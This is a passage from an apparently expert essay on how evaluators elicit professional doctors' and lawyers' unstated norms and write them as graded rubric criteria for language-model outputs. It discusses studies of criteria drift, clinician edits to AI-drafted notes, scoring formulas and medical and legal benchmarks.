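Script concordance also rewards popular answers even when they are wrong, so a panel of cardiologists in the 1980s might have given full marks for prescribing flecainide after a heart attack. And the score doesn't include the panellists' reasons. Their answers show that a clear X-ray should lower a doctor's suspicion of pneumonia only a little, but not that this is because early pneumonia may not show up on an X-ray. To learn the norm, an evaluator has to ask the panellists why they did not choose −2.

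The format would suit lawyers too. For example, an associate plans to open with a friendly letter to the employer, then learns that the deadline to file a claim is nine days away. Lawyers would judge whether the letter is now a better or a worse first step.

### Changing one fact at a time

When practitioners decide a whole case, it may be unclear which facts mattered. The evaluator can find out by changing one fact and asking them to decide again. If the verdict changes, she has probably found a norm that depends on that fact. The verdicts in this table are invented, and practitioners would have to confirm them.

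| Work to judge | Changed fact | Likely verdict | Norm it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo that gives the filing deadline on its last page | Nine days remain instead of ten months | Acceptable before, unacceptable now | Put an imminent deadline first |
| A reply to a man charged with theft that says a guilty plea would mean a small fine | He is not a US citizen | Incomplete before, dangerous now | Ask about immigration status before discussing a plea |
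| A reassuring reply to a woman who asks about "period bleeding" | She is 62 instead of 30 | Possibly acceptable before, unsafe now | Ask whether she has been through menopause |

The plea example has legal support in Padilla v. Kentucky (2010), where the US Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must tell noncitizen clients when a guilty plea carries a risk of deportation. The bleeding example comes from the grading guide in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), which faults a chatbot for assuming that such a patient is young and for not asking about menopause. Bleeding after menopause can be a sign of cancer.

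The wording of a request sometimes changes whether a professional should answer it. Cheong and colleagues reproduce guidance that allows court staff in Texas to explain how to file a small claims action, but not to say whether a small claims action or a civil action would be better. The two questions are nearly identical, but only the second asks for advice, so comparing them isolates the rule against giving it.

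Evaluators can also vary who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) keeps the core wording of 19 mental health cases the same and changes whether a clinician, a family caregiver or a patient is asking. It also includes an open-ended question, because asking which medication to prescribe would suggest that the patient needs one. Evaluators should be equally careful when they question practitioners, because asking "What is wrong with this summary?" invites them to find something.

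A practitioner who sees two versions side by side will notice the change and may assume it is meant to matter. Researchers can mix in changes that should make no difference, such as the patient's surname. They can also give each version to different practitioners, but this takes more people, and differences between the practitioners may obscure the effect of the change. Changing one fact at a time also misses combinations, such as a drug that is safe in pregnancy and safe with kidney disease but not with both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 versions of one case.

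### Who decides, and which cases they see

Both research teams recruited partly through personal connections, and most of their participants were based in the United States. Half of Cheong's participants had less than five years of legal experience. In the PolicyPad sessions, nine of the twelve legal experts were still studying for a degree, though all had at least two years of practical experience. Less experienced participants can describe what a client needs at a first meeting, but a senior partner might better judge which memos a firm should refuse to send.

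Group discussion can also hide disagreement. Feng and colleagues noticed that participants rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness to people they had just met. Cheong's participants at least wrote down their choices before the discussion, but the paper describes no second vote, so readers can't tell whose minds the discussion changed.

The researchers chose the cases in both studies, and practitioners can't reveal a norm that no case involves. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that different conversations might have led to different rules. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots that talk to adolescents, had clinicians write the cases instead. The clinicians stated whether each case came from one patient, several patients, a common pattern or their imagination. They also wrote what the teenager could reveal later and what a safe reply should include. This approach brings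 in problems that researchers wouldn't know about, although clinicians may still leave out whatever they find too ordinary to mention.

These workshops also used only cases in which a member of the public talks with a chatbot. An evaluator who wants norms for discharge summaries or memos to a law firm partner will have to write new cases.

Cheong's participants were judging the chatbots of August 2023, when GPT-4 was five months old. Their worries about invented cases and outdated training data were partly predictions about technology, so evaluators should not treat them as permanent norms. Their views on privilege and liability depend on the law, which changes for reasons other than technology. Their comments about asking for facts first have held up better. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 and argues that developers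 have reconfigured newer models to refuse less often. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations still found chatbots giving advice without asking for the relevant facts, though the audit includes both older and current models.

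## Learning norms from reactions to AI output

Some norms come to mind only when somebody breaks them, such as the rule in law that cited cases must be real. Similarly, few doctors would think to list "don't describe an examination that nobody performed" among the requirements for a clinical note. But a language model may write that a patient's reflexes were normal when nobody tested them, and a doctor who reads this about her own patient will object at once.

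Evaluators can collect practitioners' reactions to AI output by asking them to grade it, reading complaints from those who use a system at work, and studying how those users edit its drafts. But people react only to flaws in the output they see, and only if they notice them.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. This leads to criteria drift, in which evaluators change what they ask for as they see more outputs.

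In one study, nine people who build products with language models, mostly software specialists, tried out a tool for writing automated checks. The model being checked was told to extract up to three well-known entities, such as companies or people, from each of 100 tweets, but not to extract hashtags. One participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and kept the name, so that "#Nike" became "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two other participants gave opposite answers about whether this broke the rule.

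Five of the nine added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

Reinterpretation is the more worrying kind of drift, because participants who relax a rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to mediocre work. A family doctor who has read thirty AI-drafted discharge summaries that change a dose without giving a reason may stop expecting one. If an evaluator first asks for her criteria after that, she will leave out the requirement to give a reason.

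Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One discovered rules that were not in the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because participants were adapting them to a particular model's behaviour, and a new model behaves differently. They compare this to the way courts revisit old standards as new cases arise, and cite the Supreme Court justice who wrote in a 1964 obscenity case that he knew pornography when he saw it. Courts also try to treat like cases alike, which suggests that an evaluator who changes a criterion should regrade the earlier outputs. One participant instead twice marked an acceptable output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades.

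### Criteria before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift among five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. They compared these professionals with ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services, and with five language models.

Each participant wrote criteria for three requests to a chatbot, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or one for a hint for a student stuck on an algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone. Then they read three chatbots' answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones.

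The experts stated many criteria in advance, including minimum amounts of protein and acceptable calorie deficits, but they added more after seeing the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a chatbot recommended them. Another saw a chatbot describe a cereal's sugar content as "likely high" and required it to say "high" whenever the sugar exceeds 20% of the recommended daily limit.

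The largest change was in criteria about whether a client could understand the advice. The dietitians wrote none beforehand, but they added or revised an average of 4.2 each after reading the chatbots' answers. They surely wanted clients to understand them all along, so this looks like a tacit norm that came to mind only when chatbots broke it. But lay users asked for clear layout and plain language from the start, so an evaluator could also have found the norm by asking the people who receive the advice.

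By contrast, the number of criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 per dietitian to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed participants' attention. It is also possible that the dietitians had already said what they wanted to about follow-up questions, since the second count includes only new and revised criteria.

The models' criteria mostly restated the request and, later, described what the answers already contained. Unlike the experts, the models did not add criteria about missing or wrong information. They sometimes contradicted the experts. For example, one model's criteria required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted that term left out. The models were from 2024 and had deliberately simple instructions, so newer ones may do better.

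Some of the experts' additions also just described an answer they liked. After one chatbot began its answer by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a product is ideal. That could be a real norm or only a good feature of one answer. Szymanski and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting in machine learning, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Their study can't show how much of the drift was overfitting. It also had no comparison group that spent fifteen more minutes thinking without seeing answers, so the experts might have made some of the additions anyway.

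An evaluator can check a new criterion by applying it to another system's output and to good work by a person. If the dietitian would accept a colleague's advice that fails the criterion, the criterion probably isn't a norm. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then later review the output slowly for errors and omissions. The evaluator can also compare the lists from these two steps to see roughly how much each expert left out at first.

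### A team that wrote criteria with experts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how learning norms from reactions to AI output works under ordinary time pressure. The first author spent twelve weeks with a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching.

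The three developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with small groups of the university's teaching experts. The experts edited the draft criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with the scores a model grader had given them, and tried the chatbot themselves. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified the criterion's wording or added context.

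Even so, the experts made only minor changes. Szymanski and colleagues say this was because the experts could not edit a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed. Another likely reason is that they started from a draft, which can make gaps hard to notice.

The experts also found it hard to remember what they were supposed to judge. One kept thinking about what the chatbot should do, when the task was to judge the criteria. Since evaluators need to know what experts want from the chatbot, it may be better to let practitioners criticise the output and have someone else turn their criticisms into criteria.

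Later the team asked experts to grade whole conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers took over the grading. The developers were also inclined to replace any criterion on which most answers got perfect scores, because it didn't help them compare their chatbot with another model. Replacing such criteria makes sense when comparing models, but it is risky for safety. A model that has cited only real cases in a hundred memos may invent one in the next, and that memo will pass if the rubric no longer has a criterion for invented cases.

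Doctors and lawyers would probably face some of the same difficulties, because judging criteria instead of answers is confusing and grading long conversations is dull. The experts' goodwill may be harder to reproduce, since they trusted their own university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Bad teaching advice is also less dangerous than bad medical advice, so letting developers stand in for experts was less risky than it would be in medicine.

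### Turning complaints into questions

Practitioners who use an AI system at work complain about it without anyone having to organise a workshop. Many clinicians now use ambient scribes, which record a visit and draft the clinical note. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, turned clinicians' comments on such notes into a checklist. Most of them work for Abridge, a company that makes an ambient scribe. They started with about 22,000 visits for which a clinician had written a comment and given the note one to five stars, and concentrated on the part of the note that contains the diagnosis and plan. The procedure has five steps:

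1. A language model reads the comments in batches and proposes yes/no questions, with "yes" always meaning a better note.
2. Software groups questions that are nearly the same, and a model merges each group into one.
3. A model removes questions that don't apply to every visit or that require reading another part of the note.
4. For each remaining question, a model rewrites ten good notes so that they should fail. The question survives only if a model grader notices at least 70% of the failures.
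5. Software picks the set of questions that covers the most comments with the least overlap.

The final checklist had 25 questions. Zhou and colleagues compared it with ten questions that a model wrote without seeing any comments. Clinical experts had compared 109 pairs of notes, and the notes they preferred scored significantly higher on the checklist based on comments, but not on the ten questions.

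That is some evidence that complaints contain information a model would not have produced without them. But the ten questions already covered 97.8% of the comments, and the longer checklist covered 98.8%. High coverage doesn't show that a checklist captures what the clinician meant, because a broad question, such as whether the plan is detailed, will count as covering almost any complaint about a plan.

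The third step is a problem for tacit norms because many of them apply only in certain circumstances. It removed a question about whether the plan covers all the chronic conditions discussed, because some patients have no chronic conditions. It could also remove "Does the summary name every pending test?", because some patients have no pending tests.

### Splitting up a complaint

In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of filtering discards some of the most common complaints, because a single complaint often combines several questions. They count 97 candidate questions in Zhou's procedure and say 20 survived, although Zhou and colleagues report 25. Gupta and colleagues all work for Suki, which makes a competing scribe.

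One study examined a year of feedback from Suki's users. Bundled complaints, mostly about content in the wrong section, made up 14.3% of the total, and complaints that a grader could judge more directly made up 14.4%. It concludes that a filter like Zhou's would discard about half of the reported defects. However, this estimate excludes the 64.5% of complaints that the study's keyword search could not classify.

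The complaint "Content is in the wrong section" shows how a complaint is split up. A clinical note normally has separate sections for the history (what the patient reports), the physical exam, test results, and the assessment and plan, so a sentence recommending a cough medicine doesn't belong in the history. But a grader given only the complaint has to guess which content belongs in which section.

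Gupta and colleagues first distinguish the possible errors. If the recommendation also appears in the plan, the copy in the history is redundant. If it doesn't, the plan also has an omission, which another check covers.

They then write one check for each way content can end up in the wrong section: plans in the history, history in the plan, symptoms in the physical exam, and test results in the physical exam. Each check has its own rules. For example, a sentence in the history fails if it contains a plan or a definite diagnosis, but it may describe symptoms or quote the patient.

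They also check for repetition only within individual sections, because reviewers judge repeats across sections inconsistently. Finally, they set aside preferences, such as whether the plan belongs in the history, since some clinicians want it there and don't consider it an error.

An evaluator could treat a law partner's complaints the same way. They might turn "This memo reads like an exam answer" into three questions: does the memo give its conclusion on the first page, does it apply the law to the client's facts, and does it leave out the history of the doctrine?

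### How well the separate checks work

To test their checks, Gupta and colleagues took 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with matching notes. They planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, such as a plan moved into the history or an invented normal examination. The median recall (the share of planted defects that a grader finds) across the eleven kinds was 0.95.

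A grader can easily get high recall by flagging everything. When the researchers gave the model grader only the broad complaint about content in the wrong section, it found all 126 planted sentences of that type, but it also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. The separate checks together found 109 of the planted sentences, and each flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes.

Youden's J combines the two kinds of error by subtracting the share of clean notes that the grader wrongly flags from its recall. A perfect grader scores 1, and one whose flags carry no information scores 0. The broad question scored 0.30 (1.00 − 0.70), and the separate checks scored 0.72.

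Much of this difference came from better instructions. When Gupta and colleagues gave the broad question the same procedure, rules and examples as the separate checks, its score on the same model rose by 0.32 to 0.62. Splitting the question into separate checks added another 0.19, bringing the score to 0.81. On two other models, splitting added 0.22 and 0.26.

Half of the broad question's flags on unaltered notes concerned material that the rules explicitly allow in the history, such as illnesses in the family. A clinician would know that this material belongs there and wouldn't think to say so when complaining. An evaluator can learn from a complaint that a norm exists, but someone still has to elicit its exceptions. A single clinician supplied the rewritten version in this study, and the researchers didn't test whether another clinician would have written the same one.

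The separate checks were also worse than the broad question, on all three models, at detecting whether a note had anything wrong with it. If a note fails whenever any check flags it, the false alarms add up. The advantage of separate checks is that they show what needs fixing.

The checks found planted defects much more easily than real ones. Clinicians who reviewed the 40 unaltered notes marked 46 sentences as misplaced. The checks found only 13% of these, and only 24% of the sentences the checks flagged matched a clinician's mark. According to Gupta and colleagues, clinicians often objected that a plan belonged in the assessment, a problem that is harder to detect than a single sentence moved from one section to another.

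The checks' results also correlated only weakly with clinicians' satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues ran the checks on 1,446 notes from real use and compared the overall defect rate with the clinicians' ratings. The rank correlation was −0.15, where −1 would mean that notes with more defects always got lower ratings. The rate of plans in the history was almost the same for notes that a clinician had criticised for misplaced content (10.9%) as for other notes (10.2%).

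The researchers deserve credit for reporting these results about their employer's product. However, Suki's notes and prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole study.

Complaints also come only from clinicians who notice a defect and care enough to write about it. The graders judged that even five-star notes left out about 21% of the facts they should have included. The family doctor who later works from the note may care more about these omissions, but she probably has no feedback button.

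### What edits reveal

Clinicians who dislike a sentence in a draft often correct it without complaining. The correction shows what they wanted instead, which a complaint may not.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares drafts from ambient scribes with the final notes clinicians approved. When clinicians replaced text, they added hedging more often than they removed it, for instance changing "pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia". This suggests a norm that few doctors would list, that a note should not sound more certain than the doctor is. The dietitian who changed "likely high" to "high" was following the same norm when removing a hedge, because the amount of sugar on a label is not in doubt. Editing patterns differed between scribe products, so some of the added hedging may be a response to unusually confident wording in the drafts.

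Other edits reveal little about the quality of the draft. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied ambient-scribe data from 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties. Several of them work for Abridge, and the two lead authors did the research as interns there. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition not supported by the model's input. The doctor may have seen a lab result that the model didn't have, or talked to a colleague after the recording ended.

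Treating every edit as a correction can teach a model to make things up. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on all the edits to a set of discharge summaries, the models wrote more unsupported content. When the researchers first removed unsupported additions and personal preferences from the edits, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly wrote what the record supported. Because real edits are not publicly available, a language model simulated them by revising drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. The experiment therefore shows that the danger exists but does not measure how large it is in practice.

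The same distinctions apply to legal work. In an invented example, a partner edits an AI draft of the memo on the dismissed employee and explains the edits.

| The partner's edit | Likely reason | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the filing deadline from page four to the first line | The client has nine days left | Put an imminent deadline first |
| Changes "will win" to "has a good chance of winning" | No lawyer can promise a result | Match the wording to the strength of the case |
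| Adds that the client has found a new job | The client told her by phone | Ask about new work, because it can reduce damages |
| Changes "prior to" to "before" | Taste | Probably nothing, unless other partners do the same |

An unsupported addition, such as the new job, can still reveal a norm. The model couldn't have known about the job, so it would be unfair to fail the memo for omitting it. But the memo could have listed the client's current employment as something to find out. Law firms have plenty of edits like this because lawyers routinely send each other drafts with tracked changes, although client confidentiality limits who may study them.

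### What edits hide

Some clinicians edit AI drafts much more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) counts everyday and clinical terms in drafts and final notes. Most clinicians (175, or 84.5%) were moderate editors, who reduced the number of everyday terms by 16.5 on average, while 28 heavy editors reduced it by 133. The heavy editors cut a similar number of clinical terms, so they were probably restructuring whole drafts instead of replacing lay language with medical language.

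If all the clinicians edited the same number of notes, those 28 people would account for more than half of the everyday terms that the two groups removed. An evaluator who pools all the edits could therefore mistake a few people's habits for the profession's norms. Counting how many clinicians make a certain kind of change is safer than counting how often the change occurs.

Frequent edits don't always improve care. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to approve. In simulated consultations, physicians often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement after the edits in measures such as the suitability of the diagnoses and management plans. Shorter notes still save the next reader time, which those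 measures don't include. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that a note is clinically safer because a physician has changed it.

Treating unedited text as approved is even riskier. A doctor at the end of a long shift may sign a draft that she would have corrected in the morning. She also can't correct an omission she doesn't know about. Many physicians don't know that a test is still pending when they discharge a patient, so they would presumably sign a draft that left it out, and someone reviewing their edits would then conclude that the omission was acceptable to them.

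Evaluators can test whether practitioners overlook defects by planting some in drafts that won't be used for real patients or clients and seeing which ones the practitioners correct. If a draft omits a lab culture and no doctor adds it, the evaluator can point out the omission and ask whether they would still sign. A doctor who says "no, I missed that" holds the norm but overlooked the breach. If she would sign anyway, the evaluator should ask why before making the culture a requirement.

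## Writing norms as criteria that can be graded

A law partner who hands back the memo on the dismissed employee might complain, "I had to work out the deadline myself." Another lawyer would know at once what was wrong with the memo, but a model grader couldn't use the remark to grade the next memo, because it describes the partner's experience and doesn't specify what a memo should contain.

### From a remark to a criterion

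The table shows six steps applied to this remark and to a consultant's complaint about the discharge summary that left out a blood culture. Both examples are invented.

| Step | Legal memo | Discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the remark | "I had to work out the deadline myself." | "It reads as if we'd finished." |
| 1. State it about the output | The memo deals with the filing deadline | The summary deals with unfinished tests |
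| 2. Make it checkable | The memo warns that the filing deadline is nine days away | The summary names the blood culture as pending |
| 3. Say when it applies | If the client can still file | If a result is outstanding when the patient leaves |
| 4. Set its points | +10 | +10 |
| 5. Penalise the harmful act | Says there is no hurry: −10 | Says all results are back: −10 |
| 6. Have a second expert review it | Also accept the date itself | Also accept "blood test for bacteria, result awaited" |

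A criterion has to be about the document because the grader sees nothing else. A grader can't mark "The author thought about the deadline," even though that may be exactly what the partner wants from an associate.

Making a criterion checkable mostly means leaving the grader less to decide. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, call a criterion "atomic" if the grader only has to answer whether the output meets it, not how well. A different team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, gave six rules to the legal experts who wrote criteria for their benchmark of Chinese legal questions:

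- The criterion is legally correct and unambiguous.
- It is relevant to the question.
- It doesn't repeat another criterion, and together the criteria cover the core of an ideal answer.
- It tests only one requirement.
- The grader can answer only "satisfied" or "not satisfied".
- The grader can judge it from the response alone.

The last rule is why the memo's criterion should include "nine days". A grader who has only the memo can't tell whether its deadline is right.

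The rule that each criterion should test only one requirement is easy to break, and a worked example in *LexRubric* breaks it. Three creditors have claims on a car, and one is a mechanic keeping it until the owner pays for repairs. A model correctly answered that the mechanic gets paid first. One criterion required it both to state that the mechanic's right outranks the others and to cite Article 456 of China's Civil Code. The model earned nothing on that criterion, apparently because it gave the rule without the article number. Two separate criteria would have given it credit for the rule and shown what was missing.

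Points should reflect how much the requirement matters to practitioners. Chen and colleagues allow values from −10 to +10. An evaluator could ask the partner what she would do if the memo failed only this requirement. The criterion might be worth 10 points if she would send the memo back, 5 if she would fix it herself, and 2 if she would let it go.

Negative points are for harmful acts, such as telling the client there is no hurry. The criterion describes the harmful act, so a grader who marks it as met takes points away. An omission doesn't need a penalty if the rubric already gives points for including the missing item, because a penalty would make the memo lose points twice for the same fault.

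The second expert should test the criterion by thinking of a good memo that would fail it and a bad memo that would pass. A memo that gives the date instead of the number of days is good, so the criterion should accept it. A memo that leaves the warning until the last page is bad, so the rubric may need another criterion about where the warning goes. Ideally the second expert also writes her own list before seeing the first, since people rarely notice what a list leaves out. For LexRubric, several experts independently drafted criteria for each question, and the team then reviewed and merged the drafts.

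### Scoring two memos

The usual score is the number of points an output earns, divided by the maximum positive points:

score = Σ pⱼmⱼ ÷ Σ max(pⱼ, 0)

Here pⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Penalties reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a score can be negative. One small legal model that Chen and colleagues tested averaged −0.02% on the hardest consultation questions.

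Suppose a rubric for the employment memo gives 5 points for stating the right legal rule, 5 for applying it to the client's facts and 2 for a clear summary. Memo A meets all three criteria but doesn't mention the deadline. Memo B has no clear summary but warns the partner about the deadline.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the right rule | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applies the rule to the facts | +5 | 5 | 5 |
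| Has a clear summary | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score without the deadline norm** | | **12/12 (100%)** | **10/12 (83%)** |
| Warns that the filing deadline is nine days away | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score with the deadline norm** | | **12/22 (55%)** | **20/22 (91%)** |

Memo A is ahead until somebody elicits the deadline norm, and then it is far behind, although neither memo has changed.

The number of points assigned to the deadline also matters. Memo B scores higher than memo A if the deadline is worth more than 2 points, but if the pass mark is 60%, memo A still passes unless the deadline is worth more than 8. In a longer rubric, even 10 points may be too few. A memo that earns all 100 points on the other criteria but omits the deadline scores 100/110, or 91%, which is higher than any partner would give it. For the few norms whose breach makes a document unusable, it is safer to add a rule that the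 document fails whatever its score.

The arithmetic is also a reason to penalize harmful acts rather than reward their absence. If an evaluator gave 10 points for not citing any invented cases, Memo A would rise to 22/32 (69%), and a blank page would score 10/32 (31%). If she instead deducts 10 points for citing an invented case, both memos keep their scores and the blank page scores zero.

### How six benchmarks got their criteria

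Several teams have written thousands of criteria like these. HealthBench covers conversations about health, and *Professional Reasoning Bench*, or PRBench (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), covers questions in law and finance. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses legal tasks built from Chinese court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), Chinese physicians wrote clinical cases, some based on real patients. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask simulated patients the right questions.

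| Benchmark | Criteria | Who wrote and checked them | Closest step to seeking unstated norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 48,562 for 5,000 conversations | 262 physicians | Each conversation has its own criteria |
| PRBench | 19,356 for 1,100 tasks | 182 professionals, with validation by independent experts | Professionals based tasks on their own client work |
| LexRubric | 12,337 for 649 questions | Three legal experts per question | Experts first agreed standards for recurring situations, such as missing facts or an urgent procedural risk |
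| PLawBench | About 12,500 for 850 questions | 39 legal experts, 17 of whom led the validation | Some criteria concern decisive facts that the client left out |
| ClinConsensus | 75,000 for 2,500 cases | 141 physicians, with a second physician reviewing each case | Expert interviews contributed to a list of 73 general criteria |
| MedDialogRubrics | Over 60,000 for 5,200 cases | Language models drafted them from clinical guidelines, and three experts voted on each | Experts could comment on the drafts |

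The HealthBench figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who say the 262 physicians wrote the criteria. Gong and colleagues say the physicians validated them.

The steps in the last column are mostly weaker than the interviews and workshops that an evaluator could run. A physician who writes criteria for a particular conversation has a case to react to, which helps, but she may still leave out whatever seems obvious. The experts who worked on MedDialogRubrics had even less chance to fill gaps, because they voted on draft criteria and a vote can't add a missing one. Each criterion stayed only if at least two of the three experts voted to keep it. The experts could also suggest better wording or point out exceptions.

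PLawBench has a category called "Professional Norms & Compliance", which covers adherence to legal and ethical standards, but its consultation tasks are more relevant to tacit norms. The clients in these tasks, like real clients, leave out awkward facts or say they were "defrauded" when the legal definition of fraud doesn't fit. Each criterion names a decisive fact missing from the client's story, and the model meets the criterion by asking about that fact. The rubric therefore rewards finding out the facts before advising, a norm that lawyers in Cheong's workshops also stressed. But whoever wrote the criteria had to know which facts were decisive, so this method is better for testing known norms than for finding new ones.

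Shi and colleagues also report that some models drafted a claim at a client's request even though the client had no right to sue or had picked the wrong court. A competent lawyer would raise the problem before drafting anything. A checklist of legal points could easily miss this failure.

ClinConsensus comes closest to using elicitation. Its list of 73 general criteria draws on expert interviews, existing evaluation metrics and earlier research. Some are norms that a doctor might not think to state, such as that a response shouldn't offer "please consult a physician" in place of an answer. Physicians consulted the list while writing 30 criteria for each case. About 42% of these criteria appear in only one case.

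This work takes a lot of expert time. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for reference answers and criteria for 872 questions. Only 649 of these are in the final benchmark, so each of those cost about $237. PLawBench took an average of three hours per question. Zheng and colleagues report 8 to 16 hours to write each case and another 2 to 4 to review it, at a total cost of about 1.6 million yuan. The hours and the cost are hard to reconcile, since they imply that physicians earned less than 50 yuan (about $7) an hour, though Zheng and colleagues describe the cost as approximate.

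### When physicians fail physicians' criteria

Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. Most of the physicians who wrote and marked the answers were residents, which may partly explain the result. The physicians may also have written short answers and left out what they considered obvious. Many of the criteria probably also describe things that would be nice to have, but that no physician would reject an answer for lacking.

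An evaluator could test the last explanation by asking physicians whether they would send an answer that fails a single criterion.

Zheng and colleagues used the result to set a threshold. A response that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, and each criterion from the tenth on adds one unit, up to 21. This prevents a model from getting credit for a few scattered facts. However, all 30 criteria count equally and there are no penalties. A response that meets 29 criteria gets 20/21, or 95%, even if the one it fails is the only one that matters to the patient's safety. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and leave weights and penalties to future work.

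### Vague words

Words such as "appropriate", "clear" and "sufficient" often carry over from the expert's remark into the criterion. One item on the ClinConsensus list is whether the severity of potential harm from the suggested measures is "low", but the item doesn't define low. This matters less in a list that guides physicians than it would in a rubric for a model grader. Another item is whether the response recommends medical attention with "sufficient urgency", and it includes examples of wording a grader can look for, such as "immediately" and "call 120" (China's ambulance number).

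The "clear summary" in the memo's rubric has the same fault. The evaluator can ask the partner to point to a summary she finds unclear and explain what is wrong with it. If she says she had to read to page three to learn whether the client has a case, the criterion could become "states in the first paragraph whether the claim is likely to succeed".

Evaluators can go too far in making norms easy to grade. If a partner wants a letter to the other side to be tactful, the criterion "contains no exclamation marks" is easy to grade, but many rude letters would meet it. If nobody can find a checkable statement that separates tactful letters from tactless ones, the evaluator should leave tact out of the rubric and judge it another way.

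Chen and colleagues looked for faulty criteria automatically. They had three models from the same family answer every question. The largest should usually score highest and the smallest lowest, so they flagged any question where the order was clearly reversed or the scores were too close. An AI tool then looked for vague or overly broad criteria and repaired them, and legal experts reviewed the repairs.

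This is a sensible way to find criteria that a grader marks almost at random. But the team dropped questions that still failed to separate the models after the repairs, which could remove some of the questions evaluators need most. If all three models give a client otherwise competent advice but forget the deadline, their scores will be close even though the rubric worked as intended and revealed a mistake they all make.

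### Norms that apply only under conditions

A summary should name every pending test, but this criterion doesn't apply to patients who have none. An expert who writes a separate rubric for each patient can leave it out where it doesn't apply. It becomes a problem when an evaluator uses one rubric for many patients, which is much cheaper.

Suppose the reusable rubric gives 10 points for naming pending tests and 12 for everything else, and the patient has no pending tests. If the grader marks the criterion as not met, a perfect summary scores 12/22, or 55%. If the grader marks it as met, the perfect summary scores 100%, but a poor summary that earned 6 of the other 12 points rises from 50% to 16/22, or 73%. The criterion should count toward neither the points earned nor the points possible, so that the perfect summary scores 12/12 and the poor one 6/12.

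The grader needs the patient's record, or a note from an expert who has read it, to check whether the criterion's condition holds. The summary isn't enough, because a summary that omits a pending test looks just like one for a patient who has no pending tests.

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) has one rubric for each type of task, such as summarising a court case or writing a clinical note, and applies it to up to 100 documents. It uses a human-written reference document to determine which rubric items apply. The rubric for court cases has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the claimant wants. Experts took more than ten hours to write it, or about six minutes for each of the 100 cases.

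For each item, a language model extracts the relevant content from the reference document, or returns "N/A" if there is none. The same model then compares this with the matching content from the AI system's document. But if the doctor who wrote the reference summary didn't know about a pending culture, the item on pending tests will appear not to apply.

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that fit every clinical note, which avoids the problem but excludes all norms that apply only under certain conditions.

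### Norms that conflict

Under two items on the ClinConsensus list, a response should cover common risks and shouldn't make the user's health anxiety worse. Doctors routinely balance these goals, but a grader can't tell from the two items whether a thorough, alarming answer is better than a calm, incomplete one.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study comparisons of this kind. In their example, somebody asks how to get to campus. Response A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets two:

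| Criterion | A | B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
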